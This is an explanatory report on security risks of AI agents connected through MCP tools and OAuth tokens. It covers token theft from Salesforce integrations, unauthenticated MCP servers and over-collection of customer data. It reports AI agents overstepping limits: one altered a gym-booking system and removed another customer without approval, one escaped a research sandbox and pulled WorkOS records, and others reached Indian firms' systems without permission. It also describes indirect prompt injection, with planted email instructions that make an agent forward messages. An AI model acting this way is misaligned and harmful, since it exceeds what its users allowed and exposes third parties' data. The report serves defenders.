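# How AI agents widen the attack surface: insecure tool and API connections and the over-collection of customer data

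## What is an AI agent connected to, and what is its attack surface?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing and calling tools until it finishes a task. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that reads a customer's record or sends an email. Companies connect agents to databases, mailboxes and outside services to answer customers, update records and run sales work. The term "agent" is still used loosely. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. This covers everything from a single assistant to layers of agents that hand work to one another.

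An agent differs from a chatbot because it has tools. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how a model without tools suggests a list of steps, and the user carries them out one at a time, sending the email and updating the customer database. When the model has tools, the data the user would have handled passes through software connections instead. Each connection could give an attacker a way in or let personal data leak out.

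### The agent loop

The model only produces text, which a surrounding program, the host, reads and acts on. The host first fills the model's context (all the text the model receives as input) with the company's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of the available tools. The list gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and the arguments it takes.

The model then writes either an answer or a tool call, which names one tool and fills in its arguments. The host runs the call and adds the result to the context, and the model writes again. The loop ends when the model writes an answer without another tool call.

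Many companies connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the standard's specification, a call names the tool get_weather and the location New York, and the result is a short text giving the temperature and sky conditions. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model finds and calls them based on the context and the user's request, without waiting for a person to pick one.

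### One customer's question

A hypothetical online shop has a customer-service agent with five tools, which let it look up a customer, look up orders, read the support mailbox, open a web page and send an email.

| Tool | Gives access to private data | Brings in outsiders' text | Can send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_customer | yes | no | no |
| read_orders | yes | no | no |
| read_inbox | yes | yes | no |
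| fetch_web | no | yes | yes |
| send_email | no | no | yes |

A tool that opens web pages can also send data out, because the address it requests can contain data and whoever runs the site sees that address. Customers type their own names and addresses, so read_customer also brings in some text from outsiders. The table ignores these short form fields because they leave an attacker much less room than a free-form email.

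The shop keeps its customer, sales and support records in a customer relationship management (CRM) system. The CRM has an API, an interface that other programs use to request data or actions. An MCP server, a program that offers tools in the standard form, connects the agent to that API. This server offers read_customer and read_orders.

A customer, Ana, emails the shop to ask where order 5512 is. The model calls read_inbox, and her message enters the context. It then writes a call to read_orders with the argument 5512. A client, a component of the host that connects to exactly one server, passes the call to the MCP server, which turns it into a request to the CRM's API. To show that the request is authorized, the server attaches an OAuth token, a credential that lets one service act on an account at another without the password. The token's scope, the list of actions it permits, covers reading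 orders and customer records but not deleting them or issuing refunds. The CRM checks the token and returns the order, which passes back through the server and client into the model's context.

The record contains a link to the carrier's tracking page. The model calls fetch_web, which returns a page showing that the parcel is in a depot and its address is incomplete. It then calls read_customer, which returns a flat number missing from the label, and calls send_email to tell Ana what went wrong. The job takes five calls, and no programmer wrote that sequence in advance.

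Real systems follow the same path. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency traces a travel assistant's request from the user through the model, client and server to the tool, and back. The agency calls MCP the de facto standard for such connections, and products in business, finance and law already use it. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits in July. That figure overstates the number of working systems because automated builds download the same package repeatedly.

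Salesforce, a major seller of CRM systems, said in December 2026 that its AI agents and features had handled 7.2 billion tasks in a quarter, as EconoTimes reported in *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). The comparable figure for an earlier period was 4 billion. The count includes simpler AI features as well as agents, so it gives only a rough idea of how much agents do with customer records.

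Official advice is much more cautious than this practice. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A shop that followed this advice would be unlikely to connect an agent to its customer database.

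### Attack surface and trust boundaries

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. The points where data can leave matter here because, with customer data, the harm comes from the data getting out.

The shop agent's entrances include the support mailbox, which anyone can write to, and every web page the agent might open. The tools are also entrances, because whoever writes a tool's description or controls its results puts text into the model's context. Anyone who gets hold of the OAuth token can get in without going through the agent. Email and web requests are the obvious exits.

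*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents, lists the channels, some of them less obvious, through which an agent can disclose sensitive information: the queries it builds, the results it retrieves, the arguments it gives to tools, its messages to other agents, what it writes to memory, and its final answer. With a chatbot that only answered questions, a company could enforce privacy by filtering the answer. That isn't enough for an agent, which can disclose data through the other channels before it answers. By the time the shop agent writes to Ana, it has already sent her order number to one outside system and her parcel number to another.

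A trust boundary is a line in a system where data or instructions pass between parties that deserve different levels of trust. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives the example of the line between the public internet and a private network. Calls across a trust boundary often need a check on who is calling and what the caller may do, and data that crosses it may need validation before it is used.

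MCP does set boundaries of this kind. Under the design principles in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the full history stays with the host. So a weather server cannot simply read what the CRM server returned. But the model's context is on the host's side of these boundaries, and data from all the servers is combined there. After four calls, the shop agent's context holds the shop's instructions, Ana's email, a page from the carrier's website and a customer record, all as one run of text. The model writes its next tool call from that text and can include any part of it in the arguments, whichever server it calls. The NSA similarly observes that servers with no direct connection to each other can still receive information that the client shares freely.

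Software engineers have long treated this kind of mixing as a fault. *CWE-501*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers programs that put trusted and untrusted data into the same structure, and warns that this makes it easier for programmers to trust unvalidated data. But an agent's context mixes the two by design, because the agent has to read Ana's email and the shop's instructions together to answer her.

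### What an agent adds to ordinary software

An ordinary web shop also has a large attack surface, and its software holds credentials for the customer database. But the material an agent reads can have more influence on how it uses such credentials.

An order-status page has a field for an order number, and the programmer can make it reject anything but digits. The agent, however, takes natural language. Ana's email may contain a complaint, a joke and three paragraphs pasted from somewhere else, and the shop wants the agent to make sense of all of it. No rule about permitted characters can separate a harmless sentence from a command, which makes indirect prompt injection possible. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them.

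The status page also does the same thing for every visitor, so a tester can list its steps and check each one. The agent chooses its own steps, and a differently worded email could have led it to choose different ones. Lahjouji and Colaco note that an agent with more autonomy builds its own queries, chooses which sources to combine and retrieves more than it returns, without a human inspecting each action. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. A company that bought an agent to save clerks' time has little reason to have a clerk review every call.

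The agent's standing credentials also widen the attack surface. When Ana logs in to the website, she sees only her own orders, but the shop agent's token opens every customer's record at any hour, because the shop cannot know in advance who will write. Agents commonly hold broader permissions than any single task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. They also warn that attackers can steal keys and tokens when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them badly. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, a server should check on every call that the caller has a right to the record in question. Quoting an order number does not prove that right. The foundation also says that a server's token should reach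 only what its tools need.

Together, these properties produce what security people call a confused deputy, a program with wide powers that someone with few powers can steer. The five countries' agencies give a hypothetical example from customer support. An organisation lets an agent sort support tickets and look up accounts, then adds a third-party scheduling component with broad access and no proper review. An attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on permissions that it checked earlier and stored, so the attacker can use sensitive account functions and then reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. None of these steps requires an exotic technique.

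The Frontier Model Forum and the agencies differ somewhat on how new these problems are. The Forum describes a new class of security challenges that existing frameworks were not designed for, while the agencies insist that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems and belong under the security frameworks organisations already have. They disagree less than this suggests, because the Forum also says in its brief that conventional controls suit the layer where the agent reaches its tools, and that the hard-to-predict failures come from the model and the software that directs it. For the shop, this means that the token and the API pose familiar problems with familiar remedies, while the model's reading of Ana's email poses a less familiar one.

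### Harm with and without an attacker

An attacker can take customer data by stealing a token, exploiting a faulty interface, planting text where the agent will read it or offering a deceptive tool. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, a stranger's email contains hidden instructions that make the user's email agent collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them. This is possible because the email agent, like the shop agent, can read text from strangers, access private data and send messages out.

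An agent can also expose data without an attacker, by collecting or sharing too much during a legitimate task. Suppose the shop agent, trying to get Ana's parcel released, emails the carrier her whole customer record when the carrier needs only her flat number. Giving a tool or another party more personal data than it needs for its part of the task is called over-sharing. The task would be logged as successful, and a filter for hostile text would not flag the email because it contains none.

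Agents do overstep in this way without anyone attacking them. In August 2026 an AI assistant in Australia altered a gym-booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list, as GovTech Review reported in *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The user had not approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it. No personal data leaked, but the agent harmed a third party while trying to do what its user wanted.

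Both kinds of harm grow with the amount of data the agent can reach. Data minimisation limits them by collecting, using and keeping only the personal data that a stated purpose requires. It began as a privacy principle and is now a duty under data-protection law. Its opposite, over-collection, means acquiring more personal data than the task or purpose needs. To answer Ana, the agent needs her order, her address and her email address. If read_customer returns the full record, her date of birth, her phone number and the notes on her past complaints also enter the context. Any later tool call can then leak them, either because a planted instruction prompts the call or because the model includes too much. A thief with the token gets the same extra data for every customer on file. Encryption and access checks make a leak less likely, but if they fail, minimisation still limits what the leak can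 contain.

Lahjouji and Colaco observe that the more an agent redacts or withholds, the less useful its answers become. A shop agent without access to addresses could still have told Ana that her parcel was in a depot and that its address was incomplete, but not that the flat number was missing.

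## Why do attackers target agents and the services that connect them?

The token behind the shop agent gives access to every customer record the shop holds. If the shop rents its agent from an outside provider, the provider holds that token, along with similar tokens for all its other clients. Breaking into the provider can therefore expose the customers of several hundred companies instead of one, and it need not be any harder than breaking into the shop. Attackers did this in August 2025, November 2025 and June 2026, each time copying records out of companies' Salesforce accounts without needing a flaw in Salesforce.

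### What makes a store of tokens worth stealing

A provider must store each token in a form it can use, because it has to present the real token to the CRM every time the agent reads a record. A well-run website, by contrast, keeps only a scrambled version of each password, which is enough to check what a user types but of little use to a thief. The provider can encrypt its stored tokens, but the software that runs the agents needs the key, so an attacker who controls that software can read whatever it reads, including the tokens.

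Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which the CRM accepts from anyone who presents them. A second login factor, such as a code sent to a phone, does not stop a thief who has the token, because the CRM requires it only when a person logs in. The shop's manager logged in and entered her code once, when she approved the agent's connection. Anyone who uses the token later, including a thief, relies on that approval.

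Tokens can also last a long time. OAuth often issues a short-lived access token along with a refresh token, which the provider exchanges for new access tokens. The refresh token may work for months, or until someone revokes it, so a thief who has it can keep renewing access. Companies are often slow to revoke these tokens. In a July 2026 analysis of thefts from Salesforce customers, Microsoft observed that organisations often create applications for temporary or one-time use and rarely remove them. The unused applications keep their permissions.

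The same analysis describes a more laborious way to get a token. In campaigns that began in mid-2025, attackers phoned employees, posed as IT support and talked them through approving a malicious application disguised as Data Loader, a genuine Salesforce tool. The approval gave the attackers the employee's own access to the CRM, but each new company required at least one more successful phone call. The attackers then turned to the providers, where one intrusion produced tokens for many companies at once. Microsoft associates both methods with the extortion group ShinyHunters because the techniques overlap, though this is weaker evidence than identifying the people involved.

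### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent from the software company Salesloft that handles sales leads for other businesses, many of which had connected it to their Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, described for Google's threat intelligence group how an attacker used those connections from as early as 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. Google tracks the attacker as UNC6395 and had not identified who it was.

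A single token taken from Salesloft gave the attacker access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift, as Tyler McLellan, one of the Google analysts, explained in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. Larsen and colleagues did not explain how the attacker got that token, and they published while Salesloft's investigation was still under way.

In each Salesforce account, the attacker first counted the customer accounts, possible sales, users and support cases, using short queries such as `SELECT COUNT() FROM Case`. The attacker then requested the names, email addresses, job titles, departments and phone numbers of the 20 active users who had logged in most recently. Another query requested up to 10,000 support cases.

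Support cases are a good place to look for secrets because people who need help with a system sometimes paste its passwords into their messages, and companies may keep those messages for years. After copying the data out, the attacker searched it for passwords, access keys for Amazon's cloud service, and tokens to Snowflake, a service where companies store large databases. The Amazon keys are easy to find because the identifiers of long-term keys contain the letters AKIA. Larsen and colleagues judged that the main purpose of the theft was to get these credentials. A company could therefore lose its customers' data and the credentials for its other systems in the same theft. In its investigations at the time, Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, had not seen anyone use the stolen credentials.

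The attacker automated most of the theft with a script. One label that the attacker's software sent with its requests was "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", which suggests a program written to go through many organisations in turn. McLellan told CyberScoop that the campaign appeared to take advantage of any organisation that used the Drift connection to Salesforce. Once the attacker had the tokens, stealing from another company took little more than running the script again, so the attacker had no reason to leave out small companies.

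Austin Larsen of Google said the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". Both could be right, because some of those organisations may not have lost data, and even 700 would be a small share of Salesforce's customers.

Salesloft first warned of malicious activity on 19 August. The next day it worked with Salesforce to revoke every active access and refresh token for Drift, and Salesforce removed Drift from its marketplace. Google said the attacks stopped at that point. But revoking the tokens could not recover data that had already been stolen, so affected companies still had to search their records for exposed secrets and replace each one.

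The theft also reached beyond Salesforce. On 28 August Larsen and colleagues reported that the attacker had taken tokens for Drift Email, a separate connection, and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They now advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the platform as potentially compromised. A company that had installed a chat agent for its sales team might have to check its mailboxes as well as its CRM.

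### Gainsight and Klue

Gainsight, which sells software for managing relationships with existing customers, has applications that connect to Salesforce. In November 2025, attackers used those connections to get lasting API access to several customers' Salesforce accounts. According to Microsoft, they explored the accounts, ran bulk queries and stole records of customer accounts, contacts and support cases. Microsoft lists the technique as the use of stolen OAuth tokens, as in the Drift attack, but does not explain how the attackers obtained them.

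Klue, a market-intelligence company in Vancouver, makes an application called Battlecards that connects to its clients' Salesforce accounts. After a theft from Klue, its chief executive, Jason Smith, said publicly that the attacker had entered through a compromised "legacy credential" associated with an integration service. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports his statement along with the findings of Huntress, a security company that was a client of Klue and a victim of the theft. Huntress concluded that Klue had created the credential to test a connection to another company's product. Klue abandoned the project, but the credential still worked.

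From there the attacker reached the systems that run Klue's integrations, collected the clients' OAuth tokens and used them to pose as Klue inside the clients' Salesforce accounts. Klue later removed unauthorised code, so the attacker had apparently altered its software too. As of Smith's statement, Klue's investigation had found no sign that the attacker had touched the content clients stored on Klue's own platform. The attacker seems to have valued access to other companies' systems more than that content.

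*Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) names five security companies among the victims: Huntress, ReliaQuest, Recorded Future, Jamf and Tanium. The insurance-services company Insurity and the social media analytics company Sprout Social also lost data. The attacker was running queries through the Klue connection on 11 June 2026. Klue identified the intrusion on 12 June, after ReliaQuest noticed the activity and alerted it. On 16 June Huntress employees began to receive emails saying their data had been downloaded, and on 17 June Salesforce announced it had disabled the connection. Two days later, a new extortion group called Icarus claimed the theft and gave Klue's clients until 22 June to respond before it released their data.

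How much harm this did is debatable. Huntress said the attacker may have taken business names, products, prices, work emails, phone numbers and salespeople's notes, but found no sign that passwords or payment details were taken. John Snyder, who runs a technology firm that uses Huntress, told Millward that it looked like "a whole bunch of normal CRM data" and that he does not normally keep very important data in such systems. Ordinary sales records are still useful to fraudsters, because a criminal who knows which product a customer bought, at what price and from whom can write a convincing message in the seller's name. Jamf warned its customers to expect messages from people posing as its employees.

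### Why sign-in monitoring missed the thefts

Companies commonly watch for suspicious logins, such as one from a new device or an unexpected country. None of the three thefts involved such a login. The customers had approved the connections long before. The attackers used valid tokens to act as the connected application and requested the kinds of records it could already read from the CRM. Microsoft found that this activity often looked the same as the integrations' normal work and that tools focused on logins showed little of it.

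The thefts did leave traces elsewhere. The Drift attacker deleted the query jobs after running them, but Salesforce's logs still recorded the activity. Larsen and colleagues published 20 network addresses from the attack, and 18 of them belonged to Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. A commercial chat agent has no obvious reason to reach its customers' databases through Tor. A company that tracked the addresses its Drift connection normally used would have had a fair chance of noticing the change.

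Few companies were probably checking this for every application they had connected. Microsoft now offers alerts when a connected application calls from a new address or starts reading a new kind of record. It has a commercial interest in the diagnosis, since the same article presents these alerts as features of its own security product. They also require the customer to use Salesforce's event-monitoring service. Still, Google gave similar advice after the Drift theft, telling companies to review the Drift connection's activity and the queries in their logs.

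### Were these just ordinary token thefts?

Nobody tricked a language model in any of these cases. The Drift attacker planted no instructions and had no need to talk to the chat agent, and the stolen tokens would have worked equally well if Drift had been a simple contact form. Klue's connection, as the company and its clients described it, linked a market-intelligence service to a CRM. Cory Michal, chief security officer of the security company AppOmni, told CyberScoop that abuse of OAuth tokens and of links between cloud services had long been a known blind spot in most companies, but that the scale and discipline of the Drift campaign surprised him. On this view, the thefts exploited the connections between services, and AI agents were not to blame.

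The objection correctly describes how the thefts worked, but it does not settle whether agents give attackers more tokens to steal. Neither Google nor Microsoft measured whether companies grant more tokens, or broader and longer-lasting ones, after adopting agents. The argument that they do rests on how agents work and on a few details of these incidents.

An agent may need more access grants than a simpler service. An order-tracking page needs access only to orders, while each of the shop agent's tools may require its own permission. Drift held tokens for both Salesforce and email, so the damage spread from one to the other. A company that wants its agent to do more will usually have to connect it to more systems, so the provider's store of tokens becomes more valuable to attackers as the product improves.

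Agents also tend to get broader access, since nobody knows which records the shop agent will need until a customer writes. This breadth probably makes theft harder to spot too. A program that copies yesterday's orders every night sends much the same query each time, so a request for 10,000 support cases would stand out. An agent writes different queries all day, so the same request might go unnoticed.

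The argument about credential lifetime is weaker. An agent that answers mail overnight needs access that outlasts an employee's working day, but so does a program that copies orders every night. Agents may add to the problem mainly through abandoned experiments, because companies are trying many uses for them and each trial can leave behind a working credential like the one Klue forgot. This is a guess based on the Klue case, which did not involve an agent as far as the published accounts show. Short-lived tokens with narrow permissions would reduce all of these differences, but companies have to choose to use them.

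### Attackers use agents too

Forgotten credentials and loose permissions used to be somewhat safer because a person needed time to find them, but agents are reducing that time. In September 2026, Spain's data protection agency reported the country's first personal data breach carried out with an AI agent. According to *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026), the agent scanned generic files and logged in, then searched the application for weaknesses on its own until it found one that let it change personal data and open invoices. *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (Markovic, 2026) notes that these details come from the affected organisation's notification, which the agency still had to analyse. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a larger campaign, in which a Chinese-speaking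 hacker reportedly used agents against more than 1,200 websites and broke into more than 100 of them over several weeks. A success rate of roughly one in twelve is a good return for an attacker if software makes the attempts.

Agents can find such openings even when nobody intends harm. In October 2026 CERT-In, India's national cyber security agency, issued an alert about agents that had reached live systems at Indian organisations and read personal and confidential records. *AI Agents Have Accessed Indian Firms' Systems & Sensitive Data Without Permission* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the agents were "used in testing" and got in with the help of exposed credentials, public code and overly broad cloud permissions. Deccan Chronicle's *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs* (2026) reports that the organisations learned of the access only when the AI provider told them after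 an internal review.

Later that month Cathedral, a young security company, said its agents had taken less than 12 hours to find ways into the internal systems of Anthropic, the AI developer. Cathedral was taking part in a programme that rewards outside researchers for finding vulnerabilities. Its agents used flaws in third-party business software to reach meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contact details for customers and partners and some basic account records. It said they had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights.

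The two companies disagree about how much this matters. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the implications for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports Cathedral's reply that it had kept its access to data to a minimum. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it had cut off the access the same day, and that it had no evidence of anyone else using the flaws. Cathedral sells security tools, so it gains from an alarming result, while Anthropic has good reason to play the result down.

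Anthropic said the researchers had first spent several days trying to break into its own software and failed. If so, the suppliers' software was much easier to break into, which helps explain why attackers target connected services, though the 12-hour figure leaves out part of the effort. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the dispute, he considered the findings significant. He said that companies everywhere struggle with the risks of outside applications connected to their systems, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

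## How do insecure tools and APIs expose customer data?

The attackers who copied records from Salesforce customers first had to get valid tokens. A badly built tool can release the same records to someone who has no token, or to an ordinary customer who mistypes an order number. These faults occur in tools built without malicious intent, and they leak data even when nobody deceives the model. Most predate AI agents and are familiar to web programmers.

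### Tools that answer anyone

The shop agent reaches its MCP server over a network. If the server is open to the internet and asks callers for no credential, anyone who finds its address can call its tools without going through the agent:

```
Call:    read_customer(customer_id=311), sent with no credential
Result:  Ana's name, email address, phone number and home address
```

When the server forwards a stranger's request to the CRM, it attaches its own token, so the CRM treats the request like any other. The stranger doesn't need to guess what the tools do, because an open MCP server gives its list of tools to anyone who asks.

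On 5 June 2026, ServiceNow, whose software holds support tickets and employee records for other companies, fixed a flaw in one of its API endpoints that could give unauthenticated users more access than the company intended. According to TechRadar's *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data*, attackers used the flaw to query tables in customers' systems, and ServiceNow did not say what kind of data they reached.

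A credential that is easy to guess offers little more protection. Sales teams at WorkOS, a company that sells login and user-management software, looked up customer accounts with an internal tool that combined CRM records with material from the company's support and communication systems. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) dates the first confirmed unauthorised access to the tool's API to 25 October. The intruder retrieved records in bulk on 30 October. That day, after the retrieval had ended, an employee noticed unusually heavy use of one of the connected systems, and the company traced the queries to the tool.

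WorkOS named four security gaps. The API was meant only for staff but was reachable from the internet. It accepted a predictable credential meant for local development. It had no rate limit, and the company's monitoring did not detect the intrusion soon enough. WorkOS sells authentication for MCP servers, so it presumably knew how to protect an API. It had already moved most of its internal tools to a platform with stronger controls, but had not moved this one.

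The intruder was itself an AI agent. A security researcher told WorkOS that the agent, built with an attack framework called ARTEX, had escaped from an isolated environment during benchmark tests. An independent forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs. The researcher said they had deleted the data without sharing it. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) notes that the claim that the escape was accidental comes from the researcher, and that WorkOS has not said how many customers the breach affected.

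The tool only gathered information for salespeople, but it exposed names, email addresses, phone numbers and job titles, along with summaries and excerpts of customers' private sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations. In its first statement, on 2 November, WorkOS said it had no evidence that anyone had reached its production services, which companies use to log their users in.

### Checking the caller but not the record

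Suppose another customer, Ben, logs in to the shop's website and asks the agent about his order, 5521, but types 5512. His login proves who he is. Whether he may see order 5512 is a separate matter, and a server that never checks it will return the order to him:

```
Call:    read_orders(order_id=5512), on Ben's behalf
Result:  Ana's order, with her name and delivery address
```

Security engineers call this fault broken object-level authorisation, or an insecure direct object reference. Ben made an honest mistake, but someone who wanted the data could try one number after another.

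Two researchers did roughly that in 2025 with McHire, a recruitment site that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use. Applicants chat with a bot called Olivia, made by the company Paradox.ai, which collects their contact details and the shifts they can work. Ian Carroll and Sam Curry tried prompt injection on Olivia and got nowhere, because the bot seemed to give only preset replies. They had more luck with a login link for Paradox.ai's staff, where they entered 123456 as both username and password, as they recount in ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*

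This made them administrators of a test restaurant with no real applicants. They applied for a job there and saw that the site fetched their application through an API, using a number called lead_id that was about 64,185,742. When they lowered the number, the API returned another applicant's name, email address, phone number and home address. After the weak password let them in, they could read everyone else's records because the API didn't check whether they were allowed to see the application for a given lead_id.

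Carroll and Curry estimated that the flaw exposed more than 64 million applicants. That number is close to the lead_id they saw, so it may count applications rather than people and include some applicants more than once. Krebs on Security (2025) quotes Paradox.ai's reply that the researchers had viewed and downloaded only five chats with candidates' information, and that no other outsider had used the account. Nobody had logged in to the account since 2019, and the company's annual penetration tests had missed it. The login stopped working within two hours of the researchers' report, and Paradox.ai confirmed the next evening that it had fixed both problems.

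An agent's tools can also let one user read another's data. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built an investment assistant for several users and attacked it in nine ways. In one attack, a user changed the reference to a record and read another user's data. Unit 42 built versions of the assistant in two agent frameworks, and most of the weaknesses appeared in both, which suggests that they came from the design of the tools and instructions rather than from the frameworks.

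Unit 42 recommends filtering the agent's input and tightening its instructions against most of the nine attacks, but for this one it lists only scanning the tool itself for vulnerabilities. A filter would find nothing hostile in a question about order 5512, and the model has no information about whose order it is until the tool returns it.

### The confused deputy

The shop might hope to leave the check to the CRM, which has a record of who placed each order. But the MCP server uses one service account for all customers and presents the same token whoever is asking:

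```
Call:    request for order 5512, with the token of the account "shop-agent"
Result:  Ana's order; the CRM's log names "shop-agent" as the reader
```

The CRM checks whether shop-agent is allowed to read order 5512, and it is. Neither the request nor the CRM's log identifies Ben, so the shop cannot tell from the log whose question led to the disclosure.

This is the confused deputy problem, which the programmer Norm Hardy named in 1988. His example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept statistics about its use, and the same directory held the company's billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system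 let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, and it could not specify whose authority it was using when it opened a file. The shop agent has the same problem. Ben supplies an order number, as Hardy's user supplied a file name, and the agent supplies the permission Ben lacks. The WorkOS tool was also this kind of deputy, because it had access to the CRM and the support systems and retrieved data from them for anyone who sent a request.

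Ordinary websites often use powerful database accounts too. A well-written site avoids the problem by taking the customer's identity from the login and adding it to every query, so Ben's search covers only his orders. The shop could do the same for people who log in before talking to the agent.

Ana, however, wrote an email, and a sender's address can be forged. Adding a field for the customer's name to read_orders would not solve this, because the model fills in that field from what it reads. If a stranger writes "this is Ana, where is order 5512?", the model may enter Ana's name, and the server will find that it matches the order. Proof of identity has to come from a part of the system that the requester cannot write to. A shop that answers questions by email may have to send the customer a login link first, which makes the agent less convenient.

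### Tokens that permit too much or reach the wrong service

A narrow scope limits what any of these faults can expose. To answer questions about deliveries, the shop agent needs to read orders and addresses. Suppose the employee who set up the connection chose full access to the CRM, which saved the trouble of working out which permissions the agent needed. Months later a developer adds a search tool, and the model uses it to look for earlier messages about Ana's parcel:

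```
Call:    search_crm(text="late parcel")
Result:  200 support cases from other customers, with their complaints
```

If the token had covered only orders and addresses, the CRM would have rejected the search. The developer might not have realised that the new tool could reach support cases, because someone else had chosen the token's permissions months before.

A token can also end up with a service that should never have had it. The shop connects its agent to a second MCP server, which the carrier runs and which can rearrange deliveries. To save time, the developer sets up the agent to send the CRM token to both servers:

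```
Call:    change_delivery(order_id=5512, day="Tuesday"), with the CRM token attached
Result:  "Delivery moved to Tuesday"
```

The call succeeds and the reply looks normal, but the carrier's server has received a token that gives access to the shop's customer records. If the server logs incoming requests, the token may stay there for as long as the log does. Even if the carrier is honest, anyone who breaks into its systems could find the token.

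An OAuth token can specify its audience, the service that should accept it. The client can then request a separate token for each server, and each server can reject tokens issued for other services. Both the client and the server must enforce this separation. If the client sends the CRM token to the carrier's server, rejecting it does not help much because that server has already received it. And if the shop's own server doesn't check the audience, a token that an employee granted to a newsletter application might also give access to read_customer.

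### What MCP requires and what servers do

The authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have grown stricter in steps. The first version, in November 2024, required no authentication because its designers mainly had local use in mind, with the server running on the user's own computer. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace the later changes in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. In March 2025, MCP adopted OAuth 2.1 as the framework for authorisation over the web. The June 2025 revision required servers to check a token's audience and required support for requests that name the server a token is for. In November 2025, the project added incremental consent to scopes, so that a server can request wider permissions when a task needs them instead of collecting every permission at the start.

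All of this applies only to servers that use authorisation, which is optional. The June 2025 text of the Model Context Protocol states that "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations", and the 2026 draft includes the same sentence. Servers that are reached over the web and support authorisation "should" follow the OAuth rules, a word that in technical standards allows exceptions. Local servers take their credentials from the settings of the computer they run on. A shop can therefore put read_customer on the open internet without any login and still have a server that conforms to the standard.

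The current revision of the Model Context Protocol is dated 28 July 2026, and the project lists "authorization hardening" among its contents. In *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity*, Descope, which sells login software, says the bigger change is in how clients and servers communicate. In an updated guide to the rules, Descope also marks steps that it previously only recommended and the specification now requires.

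Two sets of measurements from 2026 indicate how many MCP servers lack authentication. Zhou and colleagues found 28,715 candidates in two databases of internet-connected machines, sent each one the message that opens an MCP session, and confirmed 7,973 live servers. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools with no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29% relied on a fixed token or key. The researchers checked a random sample of 100 servers by hand and found one that was not an MCP server.

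The second set comes from *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), which reports four scans of the internet between 15 and 24 July. Padilla confirmed 640 servers, tested 414 of them and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth. Many of those servers required a fixed token or key instead, though some of the tokens were predictable or even empty. In the 21 July scan, 106 of 464 servers (about 23%) needed no credential of any kind.

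Padilla's sample also makes OAuth look rarer than it is, because the tests left out servers that answered the first message with an authentication error, as a server that properly enforces OAuth is likely to do. Zhou and colleagues' 40.55% is the better estimate of the share of discoverable servers that are open, because their sample is much larger and includes protected servers. Neither study could examine servers inside company networks, where much customer data is likely to be.

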